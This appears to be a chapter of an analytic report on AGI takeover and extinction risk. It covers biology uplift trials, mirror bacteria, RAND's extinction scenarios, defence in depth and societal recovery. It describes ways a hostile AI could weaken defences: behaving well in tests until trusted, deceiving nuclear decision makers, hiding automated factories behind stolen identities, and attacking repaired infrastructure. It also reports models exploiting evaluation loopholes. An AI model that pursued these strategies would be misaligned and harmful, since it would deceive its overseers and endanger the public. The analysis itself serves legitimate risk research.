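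AGI could speed up vaccine design and the search for unusual illness, but it cannot put a filter into a building after the outbreak has started. Somebody has to pay for filters, sensors and stocks of masks in advance, without knowing whether an attack will come. This is the weak point in Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, because his argument relies on such equipment being in place.

### How much AI helps attackers in biology

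AI has done well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Bengio and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a person who gets good advice may still fail to carry it out, so a better test is whether people can do the work in a laboratory with AI's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate part of the process of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

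The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to rate AI's help less highly, while the others became more convinced that it would have helped them.

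So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit fits these results better than no benefit, and a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and these users.

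Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and more skilled users might have got more out of them. But participants worked in an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. More importantly for the argument about AGI, the trial tested beginners who took advice from an AI, whereas an AGI could hire trained scientists. The trial does support the idea that hands-on skill limits attackers even when knowledge is plentiful.

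Developers have become more cautious since then. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Its newer tests therefore assess whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The reviewers want Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments.

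Anthropic released its September model in two forms with different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology tasks. Anthropic judges that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain about this. These judgements are consistent with the trial because it measured how much help beginners got on average, while a developer adds safeguards when it cannot rule out serious help.

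Safeguards on chat models don't cover much of the specialised biological software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. These tools also help researchers develop medicines, so restricting them would slow some defences.

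Bengio and colleagues do not say in their chapter on biological weapons whether AI favours attack or defence. The defences they list are cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, better surveillance, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They think that using AI to detect pathogens and develop drugs and vaccines is likely to be a key part of the response. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly offence-dominant, which is plausible before such defences are installed, but nobody has measured how far the defences would shift the balance.

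### Mirror bacteria

Defence looks weakest against a threat that copies itself in the wild. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually make one.

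*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria could evade many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally helps the immune system recognise an intruder, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

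Defenders could give antibiotics to patients and perhaps protect some crops, but they could not treat every forest, river and wild animal. Adamala and colleagues therefore think countermeasures are very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread. The bacteria would also evolve as they spread, so a drug that worked at first might stop working. This reasoning is close to steps 1, 2 and 5 of the argument about AGI, with a microbe in place of the AI.

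The case rests on theory and on experiments with single molecules. Mirror bacteria might grow poorly because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for them. Michael Kay, who co-wrote the warning about them, says in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria, And Are They A Threat To Humanity?* that there is too little information to estimate the risk definitively. But the warning carries unusual weight because of who is making it. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria* lists 38 authors in nine countries. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

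Prevention looks much more promising than a cure. The 2024 paper expected the capability to be at least a decade away and to need large investments. It recommends that funders refuse to support the work and that governments prevent the production of certain key components, so that anyone who tried would face several difficult and expensive steps. Extra spending on defence may achieve little after a release, but controlling a few materials beforehand could make an attack far more expensive.

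AGI could weaken this defence by doing the research faster than people. It would still need the materials and a laboratory, so controls on components may last longer than secrecy about methods. If the controls failed, mirror bacteria could be the kind of domain that Barten and Martin's theorem requires. They would also harm people without harming computers, so an AI would have less reason than any human attacker to avoid using them, unless it still needed people to keep its computers running.

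### RAND's search for a way to cause extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines that dependence. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try.

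#### Nuclear war

Copying gives an AI very little advantage with nuclear weapons, because it does not produce more warheads. The nine nuclear-armed countries have just over 12,000. If these were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each warhead would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Jamaica. The RAND team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of them. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

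The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three routes to nuclear use that the RAND team examined. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI might take control of the weapons without permission. To deceive people, an AI could spread false stories about an enemy's intentions or feed false signals into warning systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these routes to cause human extinction.

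An AI could also make nuclear war more likely without intending to. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could raise the chance of escalation. Such a war could kill a large part of humanity, so RAND's conclusion is reassuring only about extinction. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping launch decisions with people and checking warnings through separate channels. Both measures cost little compared with missile defence.

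#### Pathogens

The RAND team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 5,000. Communities that saw a pandemic coming would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

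Even so, Vermeer and his colleagues thought that a deliberate attack with several pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. They could not determine whether the whole scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out. They also considered combined attacks, in which nuclear strikes would target the survivors of a less deadly disease.

#### Geoengineering

The remaining scenario is deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases that have a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide. Some of them stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave humans nowhere to live. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The report calls overheating with the stronger gases a true extinction threat,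 although its authors were unsure how AI would help cause it.

Hiding production on that scale would be very hard. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned gas, which other researchers later traced largely to eastern China. Producing 300 million tonnes over 20 years would mean making more than 1,000 times that amount each year. An AI could store the gases and release them all at once, but it would have to hide both the factories and an enormous stockpile. Defenders would have years to notice, unlike in a pandemic.

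### What an AI would need

The RAND team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of the scenarios:

- the aim of killing everyone;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of being present, all four would be present about 6% of the time. But they are unlikely to be independent, because an AGI good enough at planning and persuasion to get people's help could probably use the same skills to gain control of physical systems. Vermeer accepts that somebody might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

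Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown as areas where today's AI would have to improve a great deal. The incidents of 2026 show some progress on access, but none involved control of weapons or factories.

Independence from human maintainers may be the hardest of the four. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and repair data centres, the AI would soon lose its electricity. Before it attacked, it would need robots that could do this work and also make and repair more robots. Building them would take years and be difficult to hide, unless companies were already building them for ordinary use.

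In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It adds that existing safety practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. In another RAND scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Defence then depends partly on computer security and partly on physical measures, such as switches that cut a robot's power and hand-operated valves, which an AI cannot disable by changing software.

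An AI could wait to attack until people had handed over most of this work. Its need for human maintainers therefore protects people better now than it would in a highly automated economy.

### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the RAND team set the wrong test, because an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control, any more than human conquerors do. The article's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

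This is a serious objection. A permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, and RAND did not study it. Much of the difficulty in RAND's scenarios comes from reaching the last isolated communities, and an AI would not need to reach them to rule everyone else.

The article also criticises RAND for considering only three scenarios, since a system much cleverer than its examiners might think of others. No finite list can rule that out. But the same reasoning would make every claim of safety impossible to test, and one reader replied that the critics should at least describe a method RAND had missed. The reader also defended the study's narrow scope, because RAND had set out to examine extinction and not every disaster. RAND's own hypothesis has a related weakness. RAND denies only that a scenario is "conclusively" a threat, so showing that a threat is likely would not refute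 the hypothesis.

The Dutch example makes control look easier than it was. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a much stronger army, and the Germans threatened to destroy Utrecht next. They then needed soldiers, police and local officials to govern the country. An AI that bombed a city without comparable forces on the ground would frighten people but might not be able to make them obey. It would need the robots described above or many human collaborators, whom it might recruit with money or propaganda. People might also resist much longer if they expected the new ruler to kill them in the end.

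The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, largely because foreign armies drove the Germans out. After a worldwide takeover, no such armies would be left to help.

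## Resilience and recovery in complex societies

Step 5 of the argument is that nobody could contain or reverse the damage from a successful AI attack. Whether this is true depends on what the attack achieves. People have rebuilt many wrecked cities and several ruined economies, but they have never had to regain control of the whole world.

### Four outcomes

A disaster causes great harm but leaves most institutions working, whereas in a collapse they fail too. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, cited in Roman's *Theories and Models*, defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez uses a test that is easier to apply to the whole world. She counts an event as a collapse if nearly all critical systems,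 such as industrial farming, electricity and government, produce little or nothing for more than six months.

Extinction means that nobody survives. Permanent loss of control means that people survive but can never again overrule the AI.

A country can suffer a disaster without collapsing, and people can survive a collapse. People could also lose control of AI without any disaster. If companies and governments gradually handed their work to AIs that later refused to give it back, the power stations would still run and the shops would still be full, so food stockpiles and shelters would not help.

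### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible. The chance that a given risk causes extinction is then

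p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Halving any one layer's failure rate halves the combined rate, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on the layer whose failure rate can be halved the most times for the same money. Nobody can do much to contain a large asteroid impact, for example, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, they would divide a large budget among all three, because the first improvements to each are usually the cheapest.

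Independence between layers of defence is a poor assumption when the attacker is intelligent. Suppose a defence has three layers, and one attacker in ten is highly capable and beats any given layer 91% of the time, while the others do so 1% of the time. Each layer would fail 10% of the time when tested separately against all the attackers. But all three would fail together about 7.5% of the time, or 75 times as often as if they failed independently.

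An AI could also weaken every layer before it attacked:

| Layer | What it is for | How an AI could weaken it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stopping a catastrophe from starting | Behave well in tests until people trust it |
| Response | Containing a catastrophe | Disrupt communications, or make the attack look like an ordinary fault |
| Resilience | Keeping people alive and able to rebuild | Learn where the shelters, stores and backups are |

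Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release, which makes prevention less reliable. For resilience, the last layer of defence, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from somebody who deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike an asteroid, such an attacker can anticipate people's plans for survival. One of their examples is an AI that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals.

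Defenders can restore some independence between the layers by making them rely on different things. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Against an AI, the same reasoning favours paper manuals and radios that work without the internet. The AI might still persuade or bribe somebody to reveal the plans, but that would take time and might expose it.

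The three-layer model covers only extinction. To apply it to loss of control, one would have to replace e with the chance that the AI keeps power permanently. A remote village with ten years of food makes extinction less likely, but it does not weaken an AI's control over everyone else.

### How societies have recovered

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. A Happier World, a video channel that has summarised a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, points out that this did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy. The continent's population recovered in about two centuries. Hiroshima recovered much faster after the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in 1945 and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. A few trains and the water pumps were running within days, and the population returned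 to its previous level within a decade.

Both cases are weaker evidence of resilience than they seem, because the plague left fields, roads and buildings intact, and Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan and later on a growing world economy. Rome recovered far more slowly, taking about 1,400 years to regain its peak population. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so there is no historical evidence on whether societies would recover from a worse one.

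Rodriguez therefore had to reason about hypothetical cases. She assumed a starting population of about eight billion:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings, roads or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major destruction and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive destruction and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

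Her reasoning relies heavily on what she calls the grace period, the one to ten years that survivors could live on what was left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm or fish. Many would already know how, because one to two billion people live by subsistence farming. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

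The survivors would also be scattered, so one drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. In one of Rodriguez's calculations, eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is only about 1 in 3,000. She warns that this assumes the groups' fates are independent.

The calculation is much less reassuring if the AI hunts for survivors. If it raised each group's chance of dying out from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of human extinction would rise to 45%, and at 99.99% it would be 92%. Being scattered protects humanity well against bad luck, but much less against an enemy with enough drones to search for each group.

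Few people have studied these questions in depth. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which almost everyone is dead. Rodriguez spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive without modern food, water and power. She relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews, and calls her work a first step. Some of the experts she mentions think losing half the population or less could bring down civilisation.

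Survival also does not guarantee recovery. If 1% of people survived and their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would take about 460 years to return to its old level. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600. A Happier World says the survivors would probably industrialise again, but warns that people are using up the most accessible coal.

Haydn Belfield, who contributed a chapter on recovery to *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he does not rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A commenter in *Irrecoverable collapse*, an online discussion, similarly fears that a collapse could make global totalitarianism more likely later. Another participant replies that a world government would need advanced technology and a highly organised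 society, so the world would already have largely recovered by then.

### Why complex societies may be fragile

Tainter's theory gives a reason to expect collapse even without a powerful enemy. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and then they have to maintain what they have built. Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* gives the example of a sewage system, which a city has to monitor, repair and extend for as long as the city exists. In this theory, a society collapses when it no longer has the energy to sustain its complexity.

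Energy itself becomes harder to get, because people use the most accessible sources first. Let E be the amount of energy a society obtains for each unit it spends on obtaining energy. The share left for everything else is

1 − 1/E

If E falls from 20 to 10, this share falls only from 95% to 90%, but if E falls from 4 to 2, it falls from 75% to 50%. A society can therefore lose much of its margin with little visible effect and then run into trouble quickly. An attacker might cause that trouble without destroying any power stations, by making the society use so much energy to protect and repair them that little remained for anything else.

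In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim fears that technology will make the whole world fragile in this way. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. This resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis but does not require a uniquely dangerous invention or a hostile person. Useful inventions become dangerous together because each comes to depend on many others.

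His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts and each has a 1% chance of failure, the system fails 63% of the time. If every part has an independent backup that is equally reliable, this falls to about 1%. But Manheim notes that engineers often use a nearly identical system as the backup. If half of each part's failures come from a flaw that its backup shares, the system still fails about 40% of the time. When Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya, it depended on a single surviving copy of a key directory, which was in a Ghanaian office and had survived because a power cut had taken the office offline.

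Shared dependencies are often hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, carmakers learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Research that Manheim cites found that 12–13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same companies further down the supply chain. In July 2024, after his paper appeared, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to repair many by hand, but about 97% were running again within a week.

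Companies have too little reason to fix such weaknesses. Suppose a failure would cost a company $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A repair that lowers the chance of failure by five percentage points is worth $5 million to society but only $500,000 to the company. If the repair costs $1 million, the company will not pay for it.

Manheim's hypothesis also depends on several conditions. The world has to rely on complex systems that nobody can replace with simpler ones. Failures have to be rare enough for complexity to grow beyond what people can repair, and they have to spread or share a cause. He admits the hypothesis rests on a "confluence of uncertain claims", and supports it with examples rather than measurements. Computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim accepts that the hypothesis could fail if weaknesses became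 easy to predict, and AGI might make them easy to predict.

An AGI attacker could use the same predictions. Ordinary failures rarely coincide. If five independent systems each fail on one day in a thousand, all five will fail on the same day about once in a million billion days. But an attacker with access to all five can make them fail on the same day.

### An attacker that does not stop

Most of the evidence for recovery has a serious limitation, because it comes from shocks that ended and let people start repairing the damage. The Hiroshima bomb exploded once, and no opponent was rewriting CrowdStrike's faulty update while technicians removed it. The Black Death is a partial exception, since plague returned to Europe repeatedly over the following centuries, but the bacteria did not target the towns that were recovering fastest. Copies of a misaligned AGI might stay on machines that nobody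 had cleaned and attack each repaired power station as soon as it restarted.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let K be the share of essential facilities that work, ρ the repair rate when everything else is working, and δ the rate at which the attacker disables working facilities. Repair crews need electricity, fuel and spare parts, so repairs slow down as K falls:

dK/dt = ρK(1 − K) − δK

This is the equation for the spread of AI copies with the sides reversed, because now working facilities help to create more working facilities. Suppose that a repair takes a month on average when everything else works. After a single attack that leaves 10% of facilities running, society needs about 4.4 months to get back to 90%. If the attacks continue, the share settles at

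1 − δ/ρ

An attacker that disables each facility once a year leaves 92% of them working, and one that does so every two months leaves half. If it disables each facility more than once a month, repairs cannot keep up and none are left working.

Ukraine's experience shows that recovery can be possible under continuing attack. From October 2022, Russia repeatedly bombed the country's power stations and substations. In spring 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Engineers kept a reduced supply going through repairs and rationing, while neighbouring countries sold Ukraine electricity and its allies sent equipment. But this help came from countries that Russia was not bombing, and a worldwide attack could remove it.

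### What the attacker needs to survive

An AI that destroyed the electricity supply would also cut off its own power. Many data centres keep only a few days' fuel for their backup generators. Chips last longer but eventually fail. If an AI lost 9% of its chips each year and could not replace them, half would be gone after about seven years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers. An AI would therefore most need to preserve the same fragile supply chains that worry Manheim.

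The repair model changes if the attacker depends on the same facilities as its victims. Suppose that its attack rate falls in proportion to K, from a rate a when everything works:

dK/dt = ρK(1 − K) − aK²

The working share now settles at ρ/(ρ + a), which is always above zero. If the attacker can disable each facility twice a month at full strength and repairs still take a month, the share settles at one third. An attacker with its own power and chips, attacking at the same rate, would drive the share to zero.

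José Luis Ricón makes a similar point in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how an AGI might take over without exotic new technology. An AGI would at first have to work with humans to get physical resources, so it would have no reason to start with a deadly plague or a nuclear winter. It might threaten to cause one, but a credible threat could reveal its existence to governments. Ricón expects it to consider a plague only after it has built a base of power that does not depend on people.

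To build a fully automated factory, the AGI might set up companies under stolen identities, hire staff who never met their employer, and have them build robots until the factory could run itself. Ricón thinks somebody would probably notice such a factory, unless the AGI spread the work over many sites and companies. He also doubts that anyone can develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. These obstacles also apply to the hidden industrial base that Herd imagined.

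The reply has two weaknesses. First, an AI could protect the power stations and chip factories it used while disrupting whatever people needed to resist it. It would still have to keep the workers at those sites and their suppliers alive and supplied, which would give those workers some power to resist. Second, an AI might be careless, or want destruction more than its own survival. Even then, losing its hardware would make it harder for the AI to hunt down the scattered survivors in Rodriguez's calculation.

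An AI's dependence on human industry protects people only until robots can take over the work, as in RAND's scenarios. It also offers little protection against an AI that takes control without breaking anything.

### Resilience compared with alignment

Ricón thinks society should prepare to contain hostile AGIs, which he suggests may be easier than making AGI safe. He doubts that anyone will ever prove a particular AI safe, and even a reliable method of alignment would not stop somebody from building a harmful AI on purpose. He also points out that if a misaligned AGI could easily take over the world, so could one that faithfully served its owner, and resilience would protect people from both.

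Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, found the comparison implausible. He likened strengthening society to making self-driving cars safe by building taller barriers along the road, or reducing the danger of nuclear war by building bunkers. He expected it to cost far more than engineering safer AI. Ricón conceded that, other things being equal, adapting the environment costs more than making a single system safer. He still thought that bad actors and imbalances of power justified more work on resilience.

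The disagreement depends partly on how many AGIs there will be. If one careful developer builds the only AGI, Vendrov is probably right. If hundreds of groups can build one, alignment has to work every time and every group has to use it, while a better-protected power grid helps against all of their AGIs. Ricón gives no cost estimates, so his essay supports working on resilience as well as alignment, but does not show that resilience is easier.

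He was also optimistic because he expected an AGI to be too large for ordinary devices, so that securing the big data centres would contain most of the danger. He accepted that he could be wrong if engineers learned to compress models enough. Zhou and Freeman's tests on television boxes have since weakened his assumption about size, although the boxes ran their model very slowly.

### Resilience measures since 2025

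Governments and companies have begun to spend more on resilience, though often with other threats in mind. In March 2025, the European Commission published a preparedness strategy with 30 actions, including a plan to encourage households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies. Those supplies would cover a short blackout but not an attack lasting months. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and technical work on AI resilience, but did not say how much would go to each.

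Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma that applies to all such spending. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Some measures have at least been tested in practice against accidents or ordinary infections.

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal shut down within seconds. Engineers restarted them using hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, and electricity from France and Morocco. They had restored the Spanish grid by about 4 a.m. the next day. The recovery is good evidence that equipment for restarting a grid works when the fault has ended and neighbouring countries still have power. An AI that had stayed inside the grid's control systems could have interfered with the restart.

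The evidence for cleaner air is less encouraging so far. A randomised trial in four South Australian care homes, published in 2025, tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas. The main comparison showed no clear fall in respiratory infections, although a further analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%. Treating whole buildings might work better, because residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps. But stopping the disease in the earlier example would require a 54% cut in transmission.

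Ricón proposes simulating AI takeovers in detailed war games as a first step. Britain took a similar approach to disease in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise. Exercises can find weaknesses cheaply, but they help only if somebody fixes those weaknesses. Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in 2016, produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed eight of them by June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic.
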